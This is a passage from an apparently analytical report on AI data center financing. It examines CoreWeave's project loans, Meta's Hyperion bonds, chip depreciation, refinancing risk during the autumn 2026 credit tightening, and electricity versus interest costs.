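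Payments on the newer loans mostly follow percentages fixed at signing. An analyst who knew those percentages could forecast the payments fairly precisely, but outsiders don't know them because CoreWeave left the schedules out of the agreements it filed publicly. The newer loans also have coverage tests. DDTL 3.0 and 5.5 have minimum ratios, and in DDTL 4.0 projected coverage helps determine how much the subsidiary can borrow.

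#### What happens when a customer contract is cut

According to Cape Fear Advisors, changing a customer contract cannot reduce repayments on DDTL 2.1 below the schedule in force when CoreWeave signed the amendment in September 2025, unless the loan's lenders agree. If a change cuts a contract's value by 3% or more, CoreWeave must also update its repayment tracker.

The earlier example shows why lenders might want this clause. If the customer asks to pay the same $1.4 billion over a longer period and pays $100 million this quarter instead of $200 million, $1.3 billion is still to come. The 1.40 formula then supports $929 million of debt and requires a repayment of only $71 million. Under the clause, the borrower must still repay $143 million, so it has to find $43 million beyond the $100 million it received.

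If the borrower's other contracts can't bring in enough cash to repay the loan, the parent must pay. In CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025), which created DDTL 2.1, the parent reaffirmed its guarantee of the loan. CoreWeave can therefore let a struggling customer pay later, but its own payments to lenders will still be due on schedule. Suppliers often have good reason to renegotiate with a large customer, as the previous section noted, but a supplier with a loan like DDTL 2.1 would need cash of its own, or its lenders' consent, to accept later payments.

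#### Who is liable when a project falls short

CoreWeave's annual report describes its guarantees of DDTL 1.0 through 3.0 as unconditional, but Cape Fear Advisors found that under the DDTL 3.0 agreement, the parent guarantees only one of the loan's two borrowers. In a dispute, the agreement would normally take precedence over the annual report, but a worst-case estimate would treat all $2.3 billion of the loan as guaranteed. The difference is small compared with the $10.7 billion outstanding on the five other guaranteed loans.

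DDTL 4.0 is the exception because it is non-recourse apart from some limited guarantees, so its lenders can generally seek repayment only from the subsidiary. They accepted this because the customer, Meta, is financially strong. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the loan's maximum size, back the loan. Moody's rated the loan A3, and Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on it, called it the first investment-grade loan secured by AI chips.

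A parent company doesn't have to repay a project's non-recourse loan, but it can still lose the project's income. If Meta stopped paying, CoreWeave could leave DDTL 4.0 unpaid, but it would still lose cash it had planned to use for payments on its bonds.

Having many separate vehicles also diversifies risk less than it appears to. One customer accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If several loans depend on the same customer, one late payment from that customer could cause them to fail their coverage tests at once, and lenders could call on several guarantees in the same month.

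#### The principal due in 2027

The amount CoreWeave must repay in 2027 has risen each time it has reported:

| Date of accounts | Principal due in 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 4,298 |
| March 31, 2026 | 5,652 |
| June 30, 2026 | 6,184 |
| September 30, 2026 | 10,974 |

The first two figures come from CoreWeave's annual report and first-quarter 10-Q. The June and September figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the later reports. Its loan balances agree well with the earlier filings. CoreWeave owed $9.33 billion on its three oldest loans at the end of 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors' September balances are $2.9 billion lower, exactly the amount it says CoreWeave repaid. The $10.9 billion that Cape Fear Advisors reports in net new borrowing on the other four loans also matches. These checks support its account of the loans but can't confirm the 2027 total.

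That total rose by $4.8 billion in three months, probably mainly because of newer project loans and financing from equipment suppliers. CoreWeave drew a net $5.1 billion on the project loans, and its supplier financing, which typically has terms of one to three years, grew by $2.7 billion. Some of the quarter's other new debt falls due much later. The $4.2 billion of convertible notes mature in 2033, and the credit line on which CoreWeave drew $1.2 billion runs until November 2029. Changes in CoreWeave's estimates may also have contributed to the rise, since the start of repayments on DDTL 4.0 depends on when data centers are ready.

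Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, put CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue at $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. At that rate, the principal due in 2027 would equal nine months of revenue, before any running costs or interest. Revenue should be higher in 2027, because much of the new debt paid for chips that are not yet generating revenue. Even so, the repayment schedule is heavy for a company that plans to avoid new unsecured borrowing at current yields.

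CoreWeave's projects should repay their own loans. Based on the third-quarter pace, Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the 2027 principal, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, lies outside the seven project loans. CoreWeave will have to pay that amount from cash the projects release, from customer prepayments, or by raising more money. The projects will release no cash if they only break even after debt payments.

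### Hyperion and Meta's guarantee

Hyperion, Meta's data center in Louisiana, shows how much more lenders will lend against a building with a very strong tenant. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture and Meta owns 20%. The project's financing vehicle, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, or 90% of their value. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that lenders to data center landlords more commonly provide 70% to 80%.

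The money pays for buildings and long-lived power and cooling equipment, and Meta will supply the chips. Beignet's assets should therefore last much longer than CoreWeave's, which helps explain why its debt can run until 2049. At the 6.58% yield, interest on the full $27 billion is about $1.8 billion a year.

Beignet is expected to have $1.12 in cash for each $1 of interest and principal due, so its cash could fall by about 11% before it could no longer pay in full. A vehicle with $1.35 for each $1 due could lose 26%. Investors accepted Beignet's smaller margin because Meta has excellent credit and its rent is far more predictable than income from renting out chips.

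But Meta has committed to only four years at a time. Its first lease begins in 2029, and Meta would have to renew it four times, for four years each, to cover the remaining life of the debt. If Meta left in 2033, Beignet would have 16 years of debt payments left and no tenant for its huge, specialized campus.

Meta dealt with this by giving a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends or doesn't renew the leases and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, it pays the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed amount were $25 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion, provided the cap was at least that high. Beignet could use the money to pay its bondholders.

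The arrangement gives Meta some flexibility, but less than a four-year lease would suggest. Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for computing had collapsed, when the campus would also be worth least. Its payment under the guarantee would then be large and come due in a bad year for its business. An analyst should include the rent for the first four years in Meta's schedule of payments and list the guarantee separately, with an estimate of its cost in a slump. The analyst should leave Beignet's own cash out of both, because Meta can't spend it.

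This is a small risk for Meta, which has large advertising revenues. A weaker company that gave the same guarantee could face a payment larger than all its cash.

### How long chips keep earning

A chip has to earn back its cost in a few years, while a building can be rented to successive tenants for decades. CoreWeave's lenders are exposed to the chips' short earning life whenever a loan lasts longer than the customer contracts backing it.

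In January 2023, CoreWeave began spreading the cost of its computing equipment over six years in its accounts instead of five. The change reduced its reported expenses for 2023 by $20 million but did not affect the cash it received. Its liquidity depends on how much customers will pay for a chip when the chip's first contract ends.

DDTL 4.0 lasts six years from signing, so the final payments fall due at about the end of the chips' accounting life. DDTL 5.0 runs for about five and a half years, a term that CoreWeave says suits the useful life of the chips. Customer contracts tend to be shorter than the loans. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had $60.7 billion of contracted future revenue and expected to earn 81% of it within four years.

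The gap is widest in DDTL 5.5, which matures in about five years although the customer contracts behind it last three years on average (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave described this as a sign of lenders' confidence in demand for chips, but lenders also charged for the risk. The loan's interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, the usual benchmark for floating-rate loans in dollars, compared with 2.25 points for the floating part of DDTL 4.0. Some of the difference reflects the customers, since few borrowers have a contract with a company as financially strong as Meta.

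A simple case shows how far prices could fall before such a loan got into trouble. A vehicle buys $1 billion of chips, borrowing $700 million of the price at 9.5% interest and repaying the principal in five equal yearly instalments. Customers pay $380 million a year under three-year contracts, and running costs are $80 million a year. After three years the vehicle still owes $280 million. In the fourth year it must pay $140 million of principal, about $27 million of interest and $80 million of running costs, a total of about $247 million.

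New customers must therefore pay at least 65% of the original price. If the vehicle rents out the chips at 95% of that price, it has plenty of cash. At half price, it collects $190 million and is $57 million short. The parent must cover the gap if it has guaranteed the loan.

Selling the chips might not raise enough to repay the $280 million debt. If buyers would pay only 25% of the original cost, a sale after three years would bring in $250 million, even though the chips would still be worth $500 million on six-year accounting. The limit in DDTL 2.0 is based on depreciated cost rather than market prices, so a sudden drop in the price of used chips would not by itself breach it. The lenders might discover the problem only when the borrower tried to find a new customer or refinance.

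Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that companies were spreading the cost of chips over too many years, given that Nvidia brings out new products every two to three years. He estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that customers wouldn't take the older Hopper chips for free once the next generation was shipping in volume. Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development.

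Old chips remain useful after a new generation arrives, however. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, but customers will still rent old ones if the price is low enough or they can't get anything better. Google has reported running seven- and eight-year-old AI chips of its own design at full capacity. Meta lengthened the accounting life of its servers to five and a half years in the same month that Amazon shortened it for some of its servers.

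Evidence from rental contracts is more relevant to lenders than accounting decisions or product cycles. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that the company had re-rented a batch of Nvidia H100 chips at about 95% of the original price after their first contract ended. Demand was still strong in 2026, judging by the high price of Anthropic's short-term contracts and SpaceX's confidence that it could easily find other users for its chips.

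These examples make a two- or three-year earning life look too pessimistic as a general rule, but they all come from a shortage, when even older chips are easy to rent out. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so the oldest H100s are only about four years old, and nobody has yet had to rent out millions of them during a slump. A lender can be fairly confident that chips will earn well in their fourth year if computing stays scarce, but much less confident if it doesn't.

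CoreWeave's early lenders are relatively well protected. DDTL 1.0 dates from July 2023 and ends in March 2028, before its chips reach the end of their six-year accounting life, and CoreWeave has already repaid about half of the original $2.3 billion limit. Lenders to DDTL 5.5 won't know until about 2029 what customers will pay after the average contract ends. If the loan were fully drawn and repaid in equal instalments over five years, about $1 billion would still be owed then.

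## Working out what higher interest rates and scarcer credit do

Tighter credit can hurt a borrower in three ways: the interest on its floating-rate loans rises within months, it pays more to refinance old debt, or it cannot refinance at a rate it can afford. The last is by far the most dangerous, because the company then has to find cash for the whole principal and not just for extra interest.

### Floating-rate loans

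A one-percentage-point rise in the benchmark rate would add about $15.6 million a year to the interest on CoreWeave's newest project loan, DDTL 5.5. That is small for a company with quarterly revenue of $3.66 billion.

A rate rise can matter much more inside a single vehicle. The hypothetical vehicle in the previous section had $38 million a month to pay $28 million of interest and principal, a coverage ratio of 1.357 against a minimum of 1.35. If it owed $1 billion at a floating rate, a quarter-point rise would add about $208,000 a month to its interest. The ratio would fall to 1.347, below the minimum, and the vehicle would have to stop sending its parent roughly $10 million a month.

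Borrowers commonly hedge against rising interest rates by paying a bank a fixed rate and receiving the floating rate in return. Several of CoreWeave's loan agreements provide for such hedges. A hedge covers only the benchmark rate, not the margin that lenders will ask for on the next loan.

### Refinancing at a higher rate

A company that borrowed $5 billion at 9.6% pays $480 million a year in interest. Replacing that debt at 15% would add $270 million a year, for a total of $750 million. The increase would come gradually as the old debt matured. If a fifth of it matured each year, the extra interest would be $54 million in the first year and would not reach $270 million until the fifth.

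The higher cost of borrowing can also leave the company short of cash on the day it refinances. Suppose it offers new five-year bonds that still pay 9.6%, but investors want a 15% return. They would pay about $82 for each $100 of bonds, so $5 billion of new bonds would raise only $4.1 billion, and the company would need another $900 million to repay the old ones.

Data center landlords are exposed differently because long leases fix much of their rent. In October 2026, Morgan Stanley strategist Carolyn Campbell said the highest-rated data center bonds had yielded less than 5% at the start of the year and similar bonds now yielded nearly 7%, according to *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. On $2 billion of debt, two extra percentage points cost $40 million a year, which a landlord with a fixed rent can't pass on to its tenant. Campbell thought such bonds would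 be much harder to issue if borrowing costs approached 8%.

### When nobody will lend

If the company with $5 billion of maturing debt can't refinance at all, it has to find more than 18 times the $270 million.

Lenders may refuse a loan outright rather than ask for a higher rate. A higher rate makes default more likely, since it takes cash the borrower needs for other expenses. Above some rate, a lender expects to lose more from defaults than it gains in interest. And a bank that has reached its internal limit on lending to a borrower or an industry won't lend more at any rate.

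The economists Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole showed in *Private and Public Supply of Liquidity* (1998) why a worthwhile project can run out of lenders halfway through. Suppose a half-built data center needs another $100 million and will then bring in $130 million, so it is worth finishing. But its owners will run it carefully only if they keep at least $50 million of that, so they can credibly promise lenders only $80 million. Nobody will lend $100 million to get back $80 million, so the owners have to abandon the site.

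The owners could have avoided this by arranging a credit line before the trouble began. The bank would lose $20 million on this project, but it would have collected fees from all its borrowers, including those who never needed the money. The commitment has to be binding, because the bank would prefer not to lend by the time the owners want the money. Keeping spare cash from the start would also work. Undrawn project loans like CoreWeave's would not help, since the borrower can draw on them mainly to buy more equipment.

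Holmström and Tirole also found that companies can't always insure one another against cash shortages. Banks can move money from companies with plenty of cash to those that are short, but if most are short at the same time, they need assets from outside the group, such as government bonds they can sell. AI companies depend on many of the same customers, so they could well all run short together.

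### How expensive refinancing brings default forward

He and Xiong (2011), in *Rollover Risk and Credit Risk*, modelled a company that replaces each maturing bond with a new one of the same size. Leaving out some details, the cash left for shareholders in any period is:

*cash from the business − after-tax interest + what the new bonds sell for − what the maturing bonds are owed*

In a calm market, the money a company raises from new bonds roughly covers what it owes on maturing ones. If investors will pay less for the new bonds, shareholders have to cover the gap, because the holders of the maturing bonds must still be repaid in full. Shareholders will do this only while their shares are still worth something. They stop sooner when the bond market is worse, so a company can default at a level of business it would have survived in better times.

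In one of their examples, a company has a billion shares worth $10 each and $10 billion of debt due now. Its new bonds raise only $9 billion. To raise the remaining $1 billion, it sells about 111 million new shares, and every share ends up worth $9. The price would fall further if investors expected more refinancing on bad terms.

To estimate the size of the effect, He and Xiong assumed that bonds became harder to sell and that investors wanted an extra 100 basis points of yield for that reason alone. They then calculated how much more yield investors would want because default had become more likely.

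| Borrower's rating and debt maturity | Extra yield for default risk (basis points) | Share of total rise in yield |
|---|---|---|
| B, 1 year | 70 | 41% |
| BB, 6 years | about 29 | 22% |
| A, 1 year | about 23 | 19% |
| A, 6 years | about 13 | 11% |

Higher interest rates and scarcer credit hurt a company more if its debt matures soon or its credit rating is weak, and most if both are true. Gopalan, Song and Yerramilli (2014) list Enron and the railroad company Penn Central among companies that collapsed suddenly because they could not refinance short-term debt while losing money.

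The model leaves out cash reserves, which would soften the effect. It also assumes that the company can always sell new shares, which seems optimistic for a neocloud in late 2026. In October, three AI infrastructure companies, Elice, Firmus Grid and Nscale, ran into difficulty with public offerings or planned stock market listings, according to 金融界.

### What happened to companies whose debt fell due in 2007

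The harm from refinancing in a crisis is hard to measure because weak companies tend to have more debt falling due soon, so a fall in their investment might reflect their weakness rather than the timing of their debt. Almeida, Campello and colleagues addressed this problem in *Corporate Debt Maturity and the Real Effects of the 2007 Credit Crisis* by looking at long-term debt, whose maturity dates companies had mostly set years earlier. They compared companies with a large share of that debt maturing just after the third quarter of 2007, when the credit crisis began, with otherwise similar companies whose debt matured after 2008.

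Companies in the unlucky group cut their quarterly investment more than the others did, by an extra 2.5% of their capital. For a company with $1 billion of buildings and equipment, that is $25 million a quarter. The cut was about a third of what the companies had been investing before the crisis. Scott Weisbenner, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that the other companies were "just lucky enough" to have debt due at a different time.

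The study gives good evidence that refinancing dates matter in their own right, but it measured investment, not missed payments. Most of those companies could respond to the credit shortage by buying less. A neocloud that has already signed leases and ordered chips can't cut back as easily, and buying fewer chips would also reduce the revenue it needs to pay its debts. A neocloud's refinancing dates also depend less on chance, because lenders set the maturities of chip loans with the chips' short life in mind.

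### Why lenders pulled back in autumn 2026

In September 2026, investors were bidding eagerly for highly rated bonds from banks and industrial companies but were cautious about those from AI companies, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Investors were still willing to lend to large companies in general, so their doubts were about AI in particular. By mid-October, financiers were openly questioning whether AI spending could pay off, Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*.

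Banks had doubts, and in the autumn it also became slow and expensive for them to pass on the risk of the loans they arranged. A bank that arranges a $5 billion loan rarely wants to keep all of it. It sells parts of the loan to investment funds, or pays insurers to bear some of the losses if the borrower defaults, and can then lend again. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said that the bank was near its limit and that selling a loan or transferring the risk could take five months, according to 金融界. Some insurers that usually take on such risks had already told the broker Willis Towers Watson that they were at or near their limits on data centers. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a bigger discount and more interest to sell a $5 billion loan for the neocloud Volta, and the loan's yield rose above 11%.

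A guarantee from a strong company would normally solve this. But Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, thought the shortage might now be of investors willing to take on more risk tied to the same few companies, rather than of highly rated companies willing to guarantee a project. An investor that already owns a lot of Google's debt, for example, gets little reassurance from another Google guarantee.

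Reuters reported in early November that some banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to take them on, even when Anthropic or Google backed them (*Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff*, 2026). The change followed a fall in technology shares that took $2.5 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100 in one day, and midterm elections that made tighter rules on data centers seem more likely. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said that "debt investors' books have become full." At JPMorgan, the property loan category that includes data centers had grown to $29 billion, or 12% of its commercial property lending, up from 8% three years earlier.

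Investors also began reading contracts more closely. In September, Oracle had tried to postpone payments on a delayed data center in New Mexico by sending a force majeure notice, which claims that events beyond a company's control excuse it from an obligation. One hedge fund then turned down a deal because the contract let one party leave if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer had seen contracts that let the computing customer leave after a delay of 180 days or more. Under such a contract, a shortage of transformers could delay the project long enough for the customer to leave, and the lenders could lose the income meant to repay them. Lenders also checked whether projects would bring in enough cash in a recession.

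The bond manager Pimco had been one of the largest buyers of AI debt. Schmedders (2026) reports in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that Pimco put about $18 billion into Meta's Hyperion project and $10 billion into an Oracle data center in Michigan, and had sold about half of each by late October. The sales were well timed, as the Michigan bonds fell from 98.7 cents on the dollar at issue to about 88. An investor who had bought $1 billion of them at the issue price and kept them was down about $107 million. The Chinese journalist 杨 reported in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收* that Pimco also stayed out of a large Broadcom and Anthropic financing and about $11 billion of junk debt from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Pimco still bought $4 billion of SpaceX's debt at around the same time.

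Falling prices can keep buyers away. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management pointed out that an investor might like a loan's long-term return but still expect its price to drop soon below what they paid, because banks were willing to sell the next loan for less. It then makes sense to wait, and if enough investors wait, the price falls.

Some borrowers shelved their plans. Nebius, a neocloud, considered selling junk bonds in September but dropped the idea in October. It took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead, which suggests that lenders would still lend to a risky borrower if they had a claim on its assets. But each secured loan leaves a company with fewer assets to pledge for the next, so it can't borrow this way indefinitely.

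Meanwhile, demand for credit was still growing. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. Neoclouds will be competing with these much stronger borrowers for many of the same investors.

### How far the market had reopened by early December

The strongest companies kept their access to credit. The largest technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone, and Anthropic's share sale in November showed that investors would still put very large sums into the companies they trusted most.

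Credit conditions for highly rated data center projects may have passed their worst point by early November. On November 10, bonds backed by data centers with hyperscaler tenants paid about 146 basis points more than the tenants' own bonds, down from nearly 180 in late September, according to Pimco figures in 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). Pimco's strategist Lotfi Karoui expected the gap to shrink further because permit problems and higher costs were delaying construction, which reduced the supply of new bonds. His reasoning is plausible, though Pimco still owned a lot of this debt and stood to gain if he was right. Even so, it offers builders little comfort, since bonds would become cheaper to issue partly because other companies can't build.

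The recovery was far from complete. On December 2, The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) summarized a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, which found that credit spreads had widened by very different amounts over three months. The last column shows what each change would cost a borrower that refinanced $1 billion.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) | Extra interest per year on $1 billion ($ million) |
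|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 178 | 17.8 |
| Data center projects | 118 | 11.8 |
| Chipmakers | 30 | 3.0 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | 1.5 |

Oracle is a hyperscaler, but its debts are large compared with the cash it generates, and investors treated it more like a data center project than like Microsoft.

The junk bond market began to reopen to data center developers on December 7, after a gap of about two months, according to Korean journalist 황's *AI 데이터센터 업체들 하이일드 본드 시장 복귀* (2026). TeraWulf offered about $5.25 billion of bonds and Applied Digital $1.49 billion, according to *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-written market note from Ad Valorem. A very strong company backs the rent that each developer will collect. TeraWulf's tenant in Kentucky will be Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover Anthropic's rent until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three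 months. Applied Digital's tenant in Louisiana is a subsidiary of Meta. Applied Digital would use some of the bond money to repay a short-term loan it took out on November 20.

These were offers, not completed sales, and they aren't evidence that investors would lend to a neocloud without that kind of support. On the same day, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. Its reasons included expensive credit and delays with power and permits.

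### How one customer's cutback can affect many deals

Meta is the tenant at both Hyperion, which Beignet's bonds finance, and a campus in El Paso, Texas, for which a vehicle called Sopaipilla sold about $12.5 billion of bonds. Blue Owl's funds own most of Hyperion, and BlackRock's own most of the El Paso campus. But when S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, it also lowered the outlook for both vehicles, as Schmedders noted, although nothing had gone wrong at either site.

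The damage could spread even if Meta never missed a payment. If Meta announced cuts to its spending plans, investors would think it less likely to renew its leases, and both vehicles' bonds would probably lose value. The shares of companies that sell chips and equipment to Meta would fall too. A fund that owned several of these investments would take several losses at once, and might then decline to refinance a neocloud that had never done business with Meta, leaving the neocloud with a liquidity problem.

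Guarantees can strengthen the connection. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the debt, Broadcom, which supplies them, would cover the difference. Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, argues in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that this guarantee is weakest when lenders would need it. If AI developers were failing and used chips were cheap, Broadcom's business would be suffering too.

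Hepp estimates that lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion in a severe slump, or roughly 6% to 13% of the debt he counted. That debt includes about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of project and data center loans, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans secured by chips and similar assets. The private credit figure is his own estimate because nobody publishes one, and he assumed the size of the slump rather than forecasting it.

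He expects funds outside the banking system to take most of the first losses. Many of them don't depend on short-term borrowing, so he thinks trouble would probably appear as a slow series of failed refinancings and delayed projects rather than a sudden panic like that of 2008. The slower pace is reassuring for the financial system but much less so for an individual borrower, because a company whose loan matures in March must repay or refinance it then, even if the wider crisis takes three years to unfold.

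The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly warned in November that AI companies' need for outside money was linking investments in different parts of the financial system. The financing was also opaque, because companies own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from and fund one another. The ECB found that euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their close ties with investment funds and other lenders. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reported that the ECB saw a risk that a change of mood would spread losses beyond the stock market.

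### Does AI borrowing itself raise long-term interest rates?

The volume of AI debt has almost certainly widened AI companies' credit spreads. Economists disagree about whether it has also pushed up Treasury yields, which would make borrowing more expensive for everyone.

Borrowing for AI may have helped raise interest rates. Companies and governments compete for the same savings, and hyperscalers are borrowing more than they ever have. If investors have to find an extra few hundred billion dollars a year for data centers, they may want a higher return on government bonds too.

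The economist Robin Brooks thinks government deficits are the main cause. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) observes that the gap between what US companies invest and what they save is much smaller than it was in the technology boom around 2000, whereas the government's borrowing is large by historical standards. The amounts are consistent with his view, since the US deficit was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, seven times the debt that Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue in 2026.

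Brooks also treated the fall in AI shares in the first week of November as a natural experiment. If expected AI borrowing had been holding long-term yields up, they should have fallen when investors began to expect tighter limits on data centers. He found that the yield bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting ten years from now didn't fall that week. (If ten-year bonds yield 5% and twenty-year bonds 5.5%, the implied yield for the second decade is about 6%.) This measure is useful because the Federal Reserve's next few decisions have little effect on it.

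One week is not much evidence, and either of two other events that week could have hidden a small fall in yields caused by AI. The Democrats won control of Congress, which might have changed what investors expected from future deficits. Employers had also added 165,000 jobs in October, compared with a forecast of 70,000, and strong employment usually pushes yields up. Brooks allowed for the jobs figures when he looked at two-year yields, but apparently not when he looked at the ten-year yield ten years ahead. Investors may also have thought that most of the borrowing would go ahead anyway, as Goldman's forecast implied.

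Even so, the evidence favors Brooks on the main point. The ECB also attributed the rise in long-term yields to inflation and worries about public finances. AI borrowing may well have contributed to the rise, but it probably didn't cause most of it.

If that is right, a slower AI buildout would only partly help companies that have to refinance. Their credit spreads could narrow as fewer new bonds came to market, but the Treasury yield to which those spreads are added would stay high until inflation or government borrowing fell. An analyst testing a neocloud's 2027 refinancing shouldn't assume that a slump in AI would make its debt cheaper, because any fall in Treasury yields would probably be small compared with the rise in the neocloud's own spread.

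## Working out what dearer or late electricity does

High electricity prices reduce a data center's earnings, but a data center still waiting for power earns nothing while the interest on its debt falls due. If a company has borrowed most of the cost of its buildings and chips, a few months' delay can cost it more than years of high power prices.

### Who pays when the price rises

Landlords that rent out whole buildings usually charge the tenant for metered electricity at cost, as Digital Realty does with most of its larger tenants. A price rise then costs the landlord nothing unless the tenant pays late. At $52 per megawatt-hour, the average wholesale price that EIA expects for 2026, a one-gigawatt campus uses about $38 million of electricity a month. If the landlord holds the utility account and the tenant misses two monthly payments, the landlord has to cover about $76 million of electricity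 on top of the lost rent. Equinix, which rents smaller spaces to thousands of customers, buys much of its power in advance. It raised its customers' prices at the start of 2023, after European electricity prices jumped.

The tenant that pays the power bill is often a neocloud. It typically rents out its chips at prices fixed for several years, so it absorbs any increase in power costs unless its contracts allow a surcharge. CoreWeave warned in its first-quarter 10-Q that volatile power prices could materially affect its results, which suggests that its customers don't reimburse all of its power costs.

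CoreWeave protects itself partly with power purchase agreements, contracts to buy electricity on agreed terms, often for many years. It cautions that the agreements may not work as intended or protect it from long-term price changes. A neocloud that agrees to buy 100 megawatts around the clock at $55 per megawatt-hour also owes $48 million a year even if its chips are idle. If it could resell that power for only $40 per megawatt-hour, it would lose $13 million a year. CoreWeave expects to sign some long-term power contracts for new sites before it has customers for those sites.

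| Arrangement | If the market price rises | If the site is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord passes the cost to the tenant | Tenant pays more | Tenant may still owe a minimum bill |
| Operator buys at a fixed price for years | Operator pays the same | Operator must resell the power or pay for it unused |
| Operator buys at the market price and sells computing at a fixed price | Operator absorbs the increase | Operator saves the cost of the energy |

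Even a small rise in electricity costs can matter to a project that is close to its covenant limits. The hypothetical vehicle described earlier had monthly running costs of $12 million and a coverage ratio of 1.357, against a minimum of 1.35. If $4 million of those costs were electricity, a 10% rise in that bill would reduce the ratio to 1.343 and stop the $10 million a month that the parent receives.

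### Comparing power with interest

A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $52 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $456 million, and each $10 rise in the price adds about $88 million a year.

At the benchmark given earlier, such a site costs about $41 billion to build and equip. If its owners borrow 80% of that, or $32.8 billion, each percentage point of interest costs them $328 million a year. The price of power would have to rise by about $37 per megawatt-hour, or 72%, to add the same amount to their annual costs.

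How a rise in interest rates compares with a rise in power prices depends on how much the owner has borrowed. A landlord that owned only the buildings and power equipment would have about $13 billion of assets. If it borrowed 80% of their value, or $10.4 billion, a one-percentage-point rise in its interest rate would cost it $104 million a year, as much as a $12 per megawatt-hour rise in the power price. The example with 80% borrowing on all the assets, including the computing equipment, is closer to a neocloud project, since CoreWeave's lenders provide 60% to 90% of the cost of equipment.

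CoreWeave also probably spends much less on electricity than on interest. It expected to end 2025 with more than 850 megawatts of active power, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*. Using 850 megawatts continuously for three months would cost about $97 million at $52 per megawatt-hour. Even if delivery and other charges doubled that, it would be little more than a third of CoreWeave's net interest expense of $536 million in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, net interest expense had risen to $846 million, or 23% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

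Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing because the chips are so expensive. The one-gigawatt site has about $28 billion of computing equipment, and recovering that over five years takes $5.6 billion a year. The site's electricity costs about a twelfth of that each year.

### Why late power can cost more than expensive power

If the one-gigawatt site is complete but has no electricity for six months, interest at 8% on $32.8 billion comes to about $1.3 billion. A rise of $10 per megawatt-hour in the power price would take 15 years to cost that much. The owner saves about $228 million on electricity during the six months but earns no revenue from the site.

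This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the owner has already borrowed everything and bought the chips. If the owner learns of the delay early enough to postpone buying the chips, it may have borrowed only the $10.4 billion for the buildings and power equipment. Six months of interest then costs $416 million, some of which the builder may have set aside. An analyst therefore needs to know when the chips will arrive as well as when the power will. Chips that sit idle for six months without electricity also lose a tenth of a five-year earning life, and a newer generation may be on sale by the time they are switched on.

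A delay can also threaten the customer contract. CoreWeave's take-or-pay contracts generally start on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity, so late capacity often means late revenue. As the previous section noted, some contracts in the industry let the customer leave after a 180-day delay. CoreWeave has given service credits to a customer because a project had too little power. It also warns that if it fails to meet its service commitments, customers could end their contracts and it might have to refund prepayments. At the end of March 2026 it had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue (money billed or received for services it had yet to provide), more than three times its unrestricted cash. A delay at one site wouldn't let customers reclaim most of that money, but CoreWeave could have difficulty refunding even one large contract.

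#### CoreWeave's late data center

In November 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that an outside developer was behind schedule on a data center, and it cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. The customer agreed to a later delivery schedule and end date, according to Constellation Research, so CoreWeave could still earn the full value of the contract. But revenue moved to the end of a contract can't cover interest due before then.

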